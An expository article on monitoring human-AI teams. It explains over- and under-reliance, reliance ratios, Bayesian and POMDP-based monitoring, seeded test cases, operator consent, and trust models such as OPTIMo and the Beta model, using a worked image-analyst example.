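# Monitoring human-AI teams: modelling the interaction, detecting when it degrades, and intervening

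## What a joint human-AI team is and how it goes off track

A joint human-AI team consists of one or more people and one or more AI systems that depend on each other's work to do a task. Examples include a radiologist reading head scans with software that highlights suspected bleeding, and a video game player running a kitchen with a software partner. The idea grew out of decades of research on military crews and on the operators of automated machinery. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models* (2022), a chapter on military uses of AI, adopts a 2007 definition of such a team as people and AI systems "requiring collaboration and coordination to achieve successful task completion".

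A human-AI team can fail even when every member is competent at its own part, because the members may use each other's work badly. Monitoring a team means watching how its members interact, estimating how well the interaction is going, and intervening when it gets worse. The monitor is the system, or the person using a system, that does this. An intervention is anything the monitor does to change the interaction, from showing a message on a screen to dividing the work differently. A team is on track when it meets the standard for its task and each member relies on the others about as much as their reliability warrants.

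### The analyst and the detection aid

In an invented example, an image analyst works an eight-hour shift, judging whether each of 200 aerial images shows a vehicle, at 25 images an hour. A detection aid (image-recognition software) also gives a yes or no for each image. The analyst alone is right on 80% of images and the aid on 90%. Their errors are independent, so a mistake by one doesn't change the chance of a mistake by the other. After image 100, four hours in, fog drifts over the area. The aid's accuracy falls to 60%, while the analyst's stays at 80%.

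| Who is right on an image | Clear (images 1–100) | Fog (images 101–200) |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 72% | 48% |
| Only the aid | 18% | 12% |
| Only the analyst | 8% | 32% |
| Neither | 2% | 8% |

An analyst who follows the aid all day gets, on average, 90 of the first hundred images right and 60 of the second, for a total of 150. An analyst who ignores the aid gets 160, and one who follows it only until the fog comes in gets 170. Following the aid all day is therefore worse than having no aid, even though the aid is more accurate than the analyst for half the shift.

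The case also shows why "on track" needs its second condition. During the clear hours, an analyst who has weighed the aid's record and one who clicks "agree" without looking both score 90%, and their results differ only once the weather changes.

### Watching, finishing and taking part

The phrase "human in the loop" covers very different amounts of human influence over an automated process. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes them using the oracle machine, a concept from the theory of computation. An oracle machine is a program that can pause, put a question to an outside source, in this case the person, and continue with the answer. A question counts as "real" only if different answers can lead to different outputs, and the power to halt the program does not count.

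Chiodo and colleagues call it trivial monitoring when the program asks the person no real question, as when a route planner offers a driver one route to take or leave. In an endpoint action, the program asks exactly one real question and the answer is the output, as when the planner lists several routes and the driver picks one. In an involved interaction, the program asks more than one real question, with no limit fixed in advance. For example, the driver types "I want to visit my sibling", the planner asks when and with what luggage, and the exchange may end in advice to take the train. In computability theory, these three arrangements correspond to a total function, a many-one reduction and a Turing reduction, respectively.

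A person who can only approve or reject a finished output therefore falls into the weakest class, trivial monitoring, whatever their job title. This is awkward for much official practice. The analyst performs an endpoint action, because the analyst's own yes or no becomes the team's answer. If the analyst could only release or withhold the aid's report, the role would be trivial monitoring.

Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction because it gives a person more chances to catch errors, though they concede that it is harder to predict and that many small exchanges can disguise shallow engagement. Their scheme classifies interactions by what a person's answer *could* change, so an analyst who copies the aid's answer on every image still counts as performing an endpoint action, despite having no effect on the result.

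### Teammate or supervised tool

Researchers disagree about whether the AI in a human-AI team should be called a teammate. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argued in 2021 that the word raises hopes designers cannot meet, and he proposed "supertools" or "active appliances" instead, which make clear who is in control. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of collaboration frameworks, explains that, on this view, talk of teammates blurs responsibility and encourages designs that imitate human sociability.

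The committee behind the National Academies chapter acknowledged that the AI systems of 2022 fell well short of being good teammates, but it still used the term. Its criterion is interdependence. A search dog qualifies because it has its own role to coordinate with the soldier's, and it does not have to search the way a person would. A helmet or a map has no such role, even if the soldier relies on it heavily. The committee also said that being on a team does not imply equal authority, and it reported general agreement in the literature that a human should be in charge.

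Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024), in *Human control of AI systems*, criticise supervision as a way to control AI. A supervisor plans the task, instructs the machine, monitors it, steps in when something goes wrong and learns for next time. Someone who acts only when there is trouble tends to lose track of the task between interventions. The large general-purpose models of 2024 were hard to predict, so supervisors also lacked a clear idea of what abnormal behaviour would look like. Tsamados and colleagues would rather have the person contribute throughout, relying on a shared understanding of the task, open communication, firm commitments and conventions that develop with practice.

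Their evidence against supervision is stronger than their evidence for teaming. The failures they describe happened in real operations. For teaming, they cite a review of 76 experiments, most of them laboratory simulations and games, and they call teaming's promise for human control a hypothesis.

Experimenters use "team" for very different arrangements. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, sorted 54 experiments by how the members depended on each other, who led and how they communicated. In the largest group, with 18 studies, one AI system advises one person, who then decides. The analyst and the aid belong in this group, though Shneiderman could just as accurately call them a person with a tool. Another group includes a reconnaissance crew in which a human pilot, a human photographer and an AI navigator all work at once. Hughes and Habli doubt that findings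 transfer freely between such different set-ups. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026) describes the definition of an AI teammate as contentious.

The label matters for monitoring mainly because it affects what people check. Someone who thinks of the aid as a tool will test the aid. Those tests would catch the trouble caused by fog, but they would miss half of the problem, which is that the analyst stopped looking at the pictures at ten in the morning.

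### Five ways of going off track

Two of the five failures concern reliance, which is how far a person acts on the AI system's output. Reliance is observable behaviour, but trust, the expectation behind it, is not directly observable.

Over-reliance means following the AI system when it is wrong. In the fog, 32 of every hundred images are ones that the aid gets wrong and the analyst would have got right alone. An analyst who always follows the aid gets all 32 wrong. Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026), in *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, a synthesis of research from five domains, attribute over-reliance partly to fluent, confident-sounding output. Tsamados and colleagues add that trust grows as a system continues to perform well. The analyst is therefore at greatest risk around image 100, just after the aid has built up the most trust.

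Under-reliance is the opposite error, rejecting the AI system when it is right. In clear weather, the analyst can lose up to 18 correct answers per hundred images this way. According to Ahmed and colleagues, people may abandon an accurate system after one visible mistake. A system that is right 90% of the time will on average make its first mistake by the tenth image, 24 minutes into the shift. Frequent false alarms may have a similar effect. In April 2025, two men allegedly carried firearms past AI-powered scanners at the Melbourne Cricket Ground, where staff searched the people the scanners flagged. Chiodo and colleagues suggest that the searchers had lost faith in the flags and that they were tired, but it is unclear from this case how much each factor contributed.

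Members can also pursue conflicting plans. The hidden quantity in this case is intent, the sub-task that a member is currently working on. *Overcooked*, a cooking game used in experiments that Hughes and Habli reviewed, can limit each player to part of the cooking. If both players wait at the counter for ingredients that each expects the other to send, they serve no soup, even though either plan would work with a partner who went along with it. Such a pair lacks a shared mental model, a common understanding of the task, the plan and each other. The analyst and the aid are very unlikely to have this problem because the aid pursues no plan of its own. The risk is greater with systems that act over many steps.

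Loss of situational awareness is the failure that has been documented the longest. Situational awareness covers what is happening, what it means and what may happen next. *Shared Understanding in Human-AI Teams* (2026) stresses that people and AI agents must keep each other aware, which takes more effort when they work at different times. Tsamados and colleagues describe a vicious circle in which a person with little to do loses skill and sensitivity to warning signs, becomes complacent, and so notices even less the next time. The organisation may then respond with more automation.

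The best-documented case among the sources is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in March 2018. Chiodo and colleagues reconstruct the crash from the official investigation. The car had driven itself for 19 minutes without requiring anything of the safety driver. Its sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software misclassified her for the next 4.1 seconds. The driver had been looking down since 6 seconds before impact. A more attentive driver might have seen the pedestrian, but the first warning came only 0.2 seconds before impact, which is roughly human reaction time and too late for any driver to act on.

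Finally, overload is more information, alerts or options than a person can process. Ahmed and colleagues describe how it can lead to over-reliance. Designers add explanations to make an AI system easier to check, the explanations overwhelm the user, and the user falls back on accepting the output. An analyst with 2.4 minutes per image could easily do this if the aid attached a page of reasoning to each answer. The chain is plausible rather than measured, since it comes from a conceptual model that Ahmed and colleagues offer for others to test. It is still reason enough to be wary of treating over-reliance with more warnings.

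### The monitoring cycle

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe human oversight as a control loop, like a thermostat's. Overseers monitor the work, assess risks against their goals, decide and intervene. The intervention changes the work, which they then monitor again. In a joint team, the quantities that matter most are hidden, so it helps to split the assessment into estimating the hidden state and comparing that estimate with a standard. The loop then has five steps: observe, estimate, compare, decide and act.

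*TRIBE* (2026), a work on predicting team performance from communication, points out that success rates are available only after the event. It may take days, for example, to establish what the analyst's images actually show. A monitor therefore has to use indirect signs. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, which may mean that the reviewer's attention is fading.

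It may also mean that the reviewer has got better at the job. Estimation therefore has to be a separate step, in which the monitor estimates how likely the observed signs would be under each possible state of the team. The comparison then needs a standard, and for the analyst a natural one is 80%, the score available without any aid. The decision may well be to do nothing.

Intervening also has preconditions. Gaube and colleagues ask whether overseers have the authority and skill to intervene, and whether an intervention is feasible in the time available. They also separate real-time oversight from slower oversight of the whole system. Sending this afternoon's shift a message about fog would be real-time oversight, and retraining the aid on foggy images to help next month's shift would be the slower kind.

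### Updating a belief and acting on it

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise an estimate as evidence comes in. Suppose the analyst records a judgement before seeing the aid's, so that the monitor can see whether the two agree. The table gives the rates. They disagree on 26% of images in clear weather (18 + 8) and on 44% in fog (12 + 32). After one disagreement, the probability of fog is

$$P(\text{fog}\mid\text{disagree})=\frac{P(\text{disagree}\mid\text{fog})\,P(\text{fog})}{P(\text{disagree})}$$

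The updated belief in fog is the prior belief multiplied by how often fog produces this evidence, divided by how often the evidence occurs in any weather. With a prior belief of 10%, the numerator is 0.44 × 0.10 = 0.044. The denominator adds the probability of clear weather and the same evidence occurring together, 0.26 × 0.90 = 0.234, for a total of 0.278. The updated belief is therefore about 16%. If the two had agreed, it would have dropped to about 8%.

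Each result then serves as the prior for the next image. An hour of fog with the typical 11 disagreements in 25 images raises the belief from 10% to 42%, and a second such hour raises it to 83%. The belief rises slowly because the analyst and the aid disagree fairly often even in good conditions. It rises much faster when the correct answer is known, and a single confirmed error by the aid raises it from 10% to 31%.

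A belief does not yet settle what to do. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is a mathematical description of choosing actions when the state is hidden. It lists the possible states, the actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, the probability of each observation in each state, and the payoffs. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action, with no need for the earlier history. The value of holding a belief *b* is

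$$V(b)=\max_a\Big[\sum_s b(s)\,R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_o P(o\mid b,a)\,V(b')\Big]$$

The first sum is the immediate payoff *R* of action *a*, averaged over the states *s* and weighted by the belief in each. The second is the value of the position afterwards. In it, *b′* is the belief after observation *o*, and *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. The best action maximizes the total.

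If the analyst follows the aid, the expected score on the next image is 0.9 − 0.3*b* correct answers, where *b* is now the probability of fog. If the monitor tells the analyst to work alone, the expected score is 0.8 in any weather. The two are equal at *b* = 1/3, so a monitor that considers only the next image should intervene once its estimate of *b* passes 33%. The estimate typically passes that threshold after the first hour of fog.

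Because of the second sum, an action can be worth taking even if it gains nothing immediately. For example, the monitor might insert an image for which it already has the correct answer. This takes 2.4 minutes and finds no new vehicle, but if the aid gets the image wrong, the belief rises to 31%, and a second error on another such image raises it to 64%.

The hidden state includes the analyst's trust as well as the weather, and trust is harder to model. The monitor's own actions also affect it. For example, a mistaken fog warning on a clear morning may lead the analyst to ignore a good aid for the rest of the morning. A usable POMDP needs probabilities for these changes in trust too, and exact solutions soon become impractical as the number of states grows. In 2022 the National Academies committee judged that work on human-AI teaming had not yet reached the stage of computational models.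 *TRIBE* cites a 2023 model by Li, Lu and Yin that treats trust and reliance as a Markov process, which is the sort of component such a monitor would need.

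## Deciding what to measure and record

A monitor can update its estimate of the team's state only from recorded data, so choosing what to measure comes before building a model. A team is on track when it is accurate and relies on each member as much as that member's reliability warrants. Accuracy is easy to quantify, but appropriate reliance is harder because accuracy can look fine for hours without it.

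More automation improves results while everything works, but people come to depend on it and may do worse when it fails. Automation researchers call this the lumberjack effect, and the National Academies committee lists it among the field's general findings.

Useful measures of reliance have to separate the cases where the AI was right from those where it was wrong, because people who accept advice equally often can differ widely in accuracy. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, give the example of ten yes-or-no decisions and an AI system that is right on seven. Accepting all ten recommendations gives a score of 70%, and rejecting them all gives 30%, but accepting seven can give anywhere from 40% to 100%, depending on which seven.

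### Two reliance ratios

Researchers introduced two ratios for this purpose in 2023. Calculating either one requires the person's judgement before seeing the advice, the advice, their final answer and the correct answer.

$$\text{Relative AI reliance}=\frac{\text{wrong first judgements corrected by following right advice}}{\text{wrong first judgements that met right advice}}$$

$$\text{Relative self-reliance}=\frac{\text{right first judgements kept against wrong advice}}{\text{right first judgements that met wrong advice}}$$

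Each runs from 0 to 1, and a person with perfect judgement about the advice would score 1 on both.

Suppose that, in every 100 clear images, the analyst follows the aid on 16 of the 18 that only the aid gets right and on 6 of the 8 that only the analyst gets right. Relative AI reliance is 16/18, or 0.89, and relative self-reliance is 2/8, or 0.25. With the 72 that both get right, the team gets 72 + 16 + 2 = 90 of the 100 images right, the same as the aid would alone.

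In fog, an analyst with the same habits corrects 0.89 × 12 ≈ 10.7 errors and keeps 0.25 × 32 = 8 right answers. Including the 48 images that both get right, accuracy is about 67%, 13 points below the analyst working alone.

With *R* for relative AI reliance and *S* for relative self-reliance, the team's accuracy in percent is 72 + 18*R* + 8*S* in clear weather and 48 + 12*R* + 32*S* in fog. Quite different analysts can look identical in the morning:

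| Follows the aid when only the aid is right | Keeps own answer when only the analyst is right | *R* | *S* | Clear | Fog, same habits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 of 18 | 0 of 8 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 90% | 60% |
| 16 of 18 | 2 of 8 | 0.89 | 0.25 | 90% | 67% |
| 14 of 18 | 4 of 8 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 90% | 73% |
| 10 of 18 | 8 of 8 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 90% | 87% |

The formula also gives a target for *S*. If *R* stays at 0.89, *S* must be above 0.67 for the team to beat 80% in fog, so an analyst whose *S* is 0.25 is below the target well before the fog arrives.

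Researchers have not settled on these ratios. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, of which ten used this approach, ten an older one and two a third. The dispute is largely about cases where the person and the AI agree. If both are wrong and the person sticks with the shared answer, the older approach counts this as over-reliance. The ratios leave the case out because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or reached the same conclusion independently. Leaving out cases of agreement seems right for monitoring. On the older count, the analyst accepts 88 of the aid's 90 right answers in clear weather (98%), but had already reached 72 of them without help.

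The drawback is a small sample, because only 8 of the hundred clear images bear on self-reliance. If the analyst keeps their own answer on 2 of those 8, the monitor reads 0.25, with a 95% interval of about 0.07 to 0.59. Four hours of data therefore aren't yet enough to tell whether the analyst gives in nearly always or less than half the time.

Reporting only relative AI reliance or only relative self-reliance can make a design look better than it is. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance by 0.3–32.9% over explanations that only pointed to influential features, but they lowered relative self-reliance by 1.0–24.6% compared with no explanation.

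In a more recent case, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised the overall measure of appropriate reliance by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on the form of the advice. But people overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that chance could easily explain. The overall gain is therefore not evidence that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

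When targets are rare, the record should also count missed targets and false detections separately. For example, if one image in 20 shows a vehicle, a team that always answers "no" is right 95% of the time but misses every vehicle.

The ratios also describe only the person's side of the exchange. In *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, Chiou and Lee describe a rating scheme for the machine's side. It rates what they call responsivity, the ability to anticipate and give useful responses in varied situations. One criterion is whether the machine alerts its partner in good time that it can't perform as expected. An aid that keeps answering "yes" and "no" in thick fog would score badly on this criterion. The scheme was still preliminary when they described it, and a trial with human participants was yet to come.

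### What each signal shows

Because the ratios need the truth, the monitor has to work with other signals during the shift.

| Signal | What it shows | How soon | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judgements | Whether the analyst disagreed before seeing the advice | At once | An extra answer per image |
| Seeded cases with known answers | Accuracy of the analyst, the aid and the team | At once | 2.4 minutes per image, plus preparation |
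| Action logs | What the analyst opened and changed, and how fast | At once | Storage and analysis |
| Communications | Questions, plans, misunderstandings | Seconds to minutes | Transcription, privacy |
| Gaze and heart rate | Where the analyst looks, and bodily arousal | Seconds | Sensors, calibration, privacy |
| Self-report | The analyst's own view of trust, confidence and workload | When someone asks | Interruption |
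| Eventual outcomes | Whether the answer was right | Days or longer | Independent checking |

Of the signals that are easy to collect, first judgements are the most informative because they show whether the aid changed a person's mind or the person already agreed with it. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed collected them. Schoeffer and colleagues object that much real work has no step at which a person decides alone, and that a person who has committed to an answer may cling to it, so asking changes the behaviour under study. Asking every time also uses up the time the aid was meant to save. The monitor could ask on one image in five, chosen at random, but it would then record about two disagreements in an hour of fog instead of eleven.

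Action logs take little effort to collect, but they are easy to misread. In the example, the analyst's final answer matches the aid's on 96% of clear images and 91% of foggy ones, while accuracy falls from 90% to 67%. The share of images on which the analyst switches to the aid's answer changes more than agreement does, rising from 22% to 35%.

But the same rise can have the opposite cause. If the analyst tires in clear weather and is right alone on only 60% of images, switches climb to nearly 37%, and the team still scores about 88% because the aid corrects many of the analyst's errors. Advising this analyst to ignore the aid would make the team much less accurate. The log therefore needs to include the weather and the aid's software version, and preferably some independent check on each member.

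Communications matter more in crews than at the analyst's desk, where there is little conversation to record. A transcript may show that two people have different plans in mind. Silence is ambiguous, because a well-practised crew and an inattentive one may both say little. Some measures are based only on the pattern of who communicates when, not on what they say. Entropy, for example, measures how varied that pattern is.

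Gaze is the most direct measure of whether an analyst has stopped looking at the pictures, but a tired person can stare at a vehicle without noticing it. Heart rate is less direct, because coffee, a warm room or an argument can raise it. The National Academies committee mentions physiological measures as one possible trigger for changing how much a machine does, alongside drops in performance and critical events, but this isn't evidence that they can detect over-reliance.

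How much people say they rely on an AI system is a weak indicator of how much they actually do. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a correlation of 0.425 between participants' self-reported reliance and how often they followed the system's recommendations, so the self-reports accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Raees and Papangelis also conclude that trust and confidence ratings don't necessarily reveal whether reliance is appropriate. The ratings can still help explain behaviour already recorded in the log.

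Besides recording people's answers, it is useful to give them an "I can't tell" button and record when they use it. According to *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people with AI advice become less willing to admit ignorance, even when the advice is wrong and accuracy is rewarded. If an analyst stops using the button just as the evidence becomes less clear, that change is worth investigating.

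The organisation cares about outcomes, but outcome data has its own bias because it covers only the cases someone checks. If a unit sends patrols only where a vehicle was reported, it will discover false detections but not missed vehicles. To find the missed vehicles, it would also have to check a random sample of "no" answers, which is expensive and easy to cut from a budget.

### Seeded cases

Seeded cases are images with known answers that the monitor can insert among the ordinary work. Their weakness is the small sample. Ten seeded images take 24 minutes of an eight-hour shift, and if the team gets six right, the 95% interval for its true accuracy runs from about 31% to 83%. That is enough to doubt that the team is 90% accurate, but the range includes both the 67% of an over-reliant team in fog and the 80% of an analyst working alone. A hundred seeded images with sixty right would narrow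 the interval to about 50–69%, but would take half the shift. Spreading the hundred over ten shifts would take only 24 minutes of each, but the result would average over ten days of weather and be a poor measure of the team's accuracy this afternoon.

The monitor can get more information from each image by planting wrong advice. Working alone, the analyst is right on 80% of images, so ten planted errors provide about eight tests of self-reliance, as many as a hundred ordinary clear images. The monitor can also occasionally hide the aid's answer to check that the analyst can still do the job unaided.

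Planted errors have side effects. If ten images in a hundred carry one, the aid's apparent accuracy drops from 90% to 81%, and the analyst may reasonably start to trust it less. The monitor would then cause some of the under-reliance it measures. The unit also has to keep planted answers out of real reports. Seeded images have to resemble the rest, with vehicles about as rare as usual, or the analyst will learn to spot them and try harder on them.

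### The "cognitive surrender" experiments

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), a preprint from the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania, makes the largest use of planted errors among the sources. It defines cognitive surrender as adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny. It reports three preregistered experiments, with a pooled total of 1,372 participants and 9,593 answers. Each participant worked through seven reasoning problems chosen because a tempting wrong answer comes to mind first. For each problem, participants could choose to consult a chat assistant built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Hidden instructions made the assistant give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short, confident rationale.

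In the first experiment, 121 of the 359 participants worked without the assistant and got 45.8% of the problems right. Participants with access to the assistant got 71.0% right when it was accurate and 31.5% when it was faulty. They opened the chat on slightly more than half of the problems, and when they did, they followed right advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time. Access to the assistant also raised average confidence from 65.3% to 77.0%, although about half of its answers were wrong.

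In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per problem. On a single problem without the assistant, the time limit cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. How often people followed wrong advice changed little (74.6% without the limit and 72.3% with it).

In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the other participants. Their accuracy on problems where the assistant was wrong rose from 30.7% to 45.5%, still far below the 81.0% they reached when it was accurate. Because the same participants received both the pay and the feedback, we can't tell which caused the improvement.

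The follow rates are the headline numbers but the weakest part of the evidence. They cover only the problems on which people chose to open the chat, perhaps because they were stuck. The planted error was also the mistake that people tend to make unaided, so some of those who "followed" it would have been wrong anyway. Participants gave no answer beforehand, so the study can't tell which people these were, and neither reliance ratio can be computed. The comparison of accuracy is much firmer, because the study randomised who had the assistant and when it was wrong. It shows that faulty advice lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points.

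Shaw and Nave count every wrong answer taken from the assistant as surrender. By that measure, people surrendered in 73.2% of the cases across all three experiments where they consulted the assistant and it was wrong. But the measure includes participants who read the rationale carefully and found it convincing, as well as those who pasted the answer, so it doesn't show how many people actually surrendered. The experiments were also short sessions of puzzles, with an assistant that was wrong half the time, which is more often than any unit would tolerate. They are good evidence that people often fail to catch confident errors, but we can't use them to estimate how often trained analysts would. Raees and Papangelis found the same gap across the field, where 20 of the 22 experiments they examined used novices.

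In the first experiment, participants rated their confidence once, at the end, and the rating did not fall reliably as the number of faulty answers rose. In the third, they rated their confidence in each answer, and a rating ten points higher went with 22% higher odds of being right. Asking the analyst "how sure are you?" about a particular image is therefore likely to be more useful for monitoring than a questionnaire at the end of the shift.

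### Consent and the operator's record

A modest record of the analyst's work would include the aid's answer, the final answer, the time taken and the weather for every image. It would also include the analyst's first judgement on a sample of images, a few seeded cases per shift, and outcomes as they arrive. Even this would log one person's mistakes in detail, showing, for example, that in fog the analyst gave up a right answer for a wrong one on 24 of every 100 images.

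Shaw and Nave's participants gave informed consent, and the researchers debriefed them after the session. Consent means less at work, where someone who refuses may lose their job and the recording goes on for months. Seeded cases make meaningful consent even harder to get, because they work only if the analyst can't recognise them. A reasonable compromise is to tell analysts in advance that seeded images and planted errors will appear, and roughly how often, and to reveal each one afterwards. The warning may make analysts a little more careful than usual, which would make the results look better than their normal work, but secret testing would damage goodwill far more if they discovered it later.

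A more serious worry is that the analyst's log could be used to discipline the analyst. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* cites the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a complex automated system fails. A manager could read those 24 images as negligence, even though the organisation supplied an aid that fails in fog and gave no warning.

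The numbers are a poor basis for punishment, because an interval of 7% to 59% can't support a judgement about one person's diligence. Punishment would also distort the measurements, since an analyst who fears it can occasionally override the aid for show, or wait for a colleague's opinion before entering a "first" judgement.

*PAUSE* (2026), a web tool that helps people reflect on how much thinking they hand to AI, does all its scoring on the user's device and transmits nothing. This prevents employers from misusing the data, but it also prevents anyone else from learning from them. A team monitor could adopt part of this approach by running on the analyst's workstation, showing its warnings to the analyst first, discarding raw gaze and heart data within the shift, and passing on only totals for the whole group.

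Accident investigators will sometimes need individual operators' records. Before recording starts, the organisation and its operators should agree on who may open a record, after what kind of event, and whether anything in it can be used against the operator.

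## Modelling one person's trust in an AI and reliance on it

To predict what the analyst will do on the next image, a monitor usually has to estimate trust as well as record reliance. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports that early studies of AI-assisted decisions measured trust by reliance, while later work separates the two. Most trust models follow the later view and infer a person's trust from their behaviour.

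Suppose the analyst's trust in the aid is either high or low. When the analyst and the aid disagree, an analyst with high trust adopts the aid's answer 90% of the time and one with low trust 30% of the time (both rates are invented). The monitor starts with a 50% probability that trust is high. If the analyst adopts the aid's answer once, Bayes' rule raises that probability to 75%, and three adoptions in a row raise it to 96%.

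Then the analyst learns that the aid got an image wrong. Suppose that after such news 20% of high-trust analysts drop to low trust, and 2% of low-trust analysts move to high trust. Before the analyst makes another decision, the monitor lowers its estimated probability of high trust from 96% to 77%. At the next disagreement, that estimate rises to 91% if the analyst adopts the aid's answer and falls to 33% if the analyst overrides it.

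After each event, the monitor predicts how the person's trust has changed, then corrects that prediction using what the person does.

### OPTIMo: an estimate every few seconds

Anqi Xu and Gregory Dudek introduced OPTIMo, the Online Probabilistic Trust Inference Model, in 2015 for settings where a person supervises a robot and can take over the controls. OPTIMo is a dynamic Bayesian network, a map of which quantities influence which others. Each link has a probability attached, and the whole map is repeated for every time window. *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots* (Xu, 2016) describes the model in full.

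The state is the supervisor's trust *t*, a number from 0 to 1. For each window *k*, typically three seconds long, the prediction step centres the new trust on

$$t_{k-1}+\omega_b+\omega_p\,p_k+\omega_d\,(p_k-p_{k-1})$$

with some random spread around it. Here *p* is the robot's performance. The three weights *ω* belong to the individual supervisor, and stand for a constant drift, the effect of current performance and the effect of a change in performance.

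The correction step uses the probability that a person with a given level of trust would take over:

$$P(\text{takes over})=S\big(a+b\,t_k+c\,(t_k-t_{k-1})+d\,e_k\big)$$

The function *S* maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and *a* to *d* are again personal weights. The term *e* equals 1 when the supervisor has some other reason to take over, such as steering the robot towards a new target. OPTIMo multiplies the probability it assigns to each level of trust by the probability of what the supervisor did at that level. When supervisors press a button to report that they have gained or lost trust, or give a rating, it multiplies by the probabilities of those reports too.

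Xu gives the fitted weights for one participant. Trust rose by 0.0064 in each window of good performance. It fell by 0.0118 when the robot first failed and by 0.0089 in each further window of failure. With trust steady at 0.80 and no outside reason to take over, the formula gives a 99.6% chance that this person takes over, but at 0.85 the chance is about 9%. A drop in trust of 0.004 from one window to the next also makes a takeover almost certain, even when trust is nearly full. For this participant, a takeover with no outside reason therefore suggests that trust is below roughly 0.84 or has just fallen, but it doesn't show whether trust is steady at 0.3 or at 0.6.

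In the test, 21 robotics researchers supervised a simulated drone as it followed coastlines, roads and similar boundaries. Xu fitted OPTIMo to each person's first five sessions and predicted their trust ratings in the last five. The typical error (root mean square, on a scale from 0 to 1) was 0.16 with three-second windows and 0.12 with 150-second windows. A simpler regression that pooled all the participants had an error of 0.14, although it used performance data that would rarely be available live. OPTIMo's predictions correlated significantly with the ratings for only a third of participants, but this could easily be because each person gave just five ratings in the test sessions.

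### The Beta model and the trust calculation

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, dropped the behavioural step altogether. Their model predicts a person's trust from the AI's successes and failures. It represents trust by a Beta distribution, a curve over the numbers from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two positive quantities, *α* and *β*. The mean is *α*/(*α* + *β*). The update is addition:

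$$\text{success: }\alpha\leftarrow\alpha+w_s\qquad\qquad\text{failure: }\beta\leftarrow\beta+w_f$$

The weights *w* measure how strongly this person reacts to a success and to a failure. Most of Guo and Yang's participants reacted more strongly to failures than to successes.

Suppose the analyst has *α* = 18 and *β* = 2 when the fog begins, a mean of 0.90. Someone who weighted successes and failures equally would have these values after seeing the aid get 18 images right and 2 wrong. On the next ten images, the aid is right six times and wrong four times. If each success adds 1 to *α* and each failure adds 2 to *β*, *α* becomes 18 + 6 = 24 and *β* becomes 2 + 8 = 10. The mean falls to 24/34, or 0.71. The aid's true reliability in fog is 0.60, so the analyst still trusts it too much.

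The answer depends heavily on the weights. If the aid's reliability *r* stays constant, trust settles at *rw_s*/(*rw_s* + (1 − *r*)*w_f*). The last column gives this value for *r* = 0.60.

| Weight of a success | Weight of a failure | *α* and *β* after ten images | Mean trust | Where trust settles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 24 and 6 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 2 | 24 and 10 | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 4 | 24 and 18 | 0.57 | 0.27 |
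| 3 | 6 | 36 and 26 | 0.58 | 0.43 |

The ratio of the weights determines where trust ends up, and their size determines how fast it gets there. With weights of 1 and 2, mean trust falls to 0.60 after about 25 foggy images, or one hour, and then continues towards 0.43. The same analyst trusts the aid too much at the start of the afternoon and too little by the end.

The starting record also matters. An analyst who starts at 90 and 10 has the same mean of 0.90, but the same ten images lower it only to 0.84. A long good record makes the model slow to react because Guo and Yang assume constant reliability and never discount old evidence. The order of events also makes no difference, because the model only adds to the two quantities. But Xu cites psychological research in which people give most weight to extreme and recent events. One remedy is to shrink both quantities slightly before each update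 so that old evidence counts for less.

All of this assumes that the analyst finds out when the aid was wrong. If the true answers take days to arrive, the analyst's quantities stay at 18 and 2, and trust stays at 0.90 throughout the fog. The analyst might instead count agreement as success and disagreement as failure. Ten foggy images typically produce about six agreements and four disagreements, which again lowers trust to 0.71. Ten clear images typically produce about seven agreements and three disagreements, which lowers trust to 0.76, so the analyst would lose trust almost as fast when the aid is right 90% of the time.

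Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people whose task resembled the analyst's. Participants steered four simulated drones and looked for threats in the drones' images, with advice from a detector that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. They rated their trust after each of 100 trials. To predict each person's trust, the model used that person's first ten ratings, every tenth rating after that, and the data from the other 38 people. Its typical error was 0.072.

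OPTIMo's error on the same data was 0.139, but Guo and Yang had removed its behavioural inputs to compare the models on equal terms, so we can learn little from the comparison about the value of observing behaviour. Their own model also depends on questionnaires, and its error rose to 0.085 when it received a rating only every 25 trials. Because it predicts ratings, the test doesn't show whether it can predict when somebody will follow bad advice.

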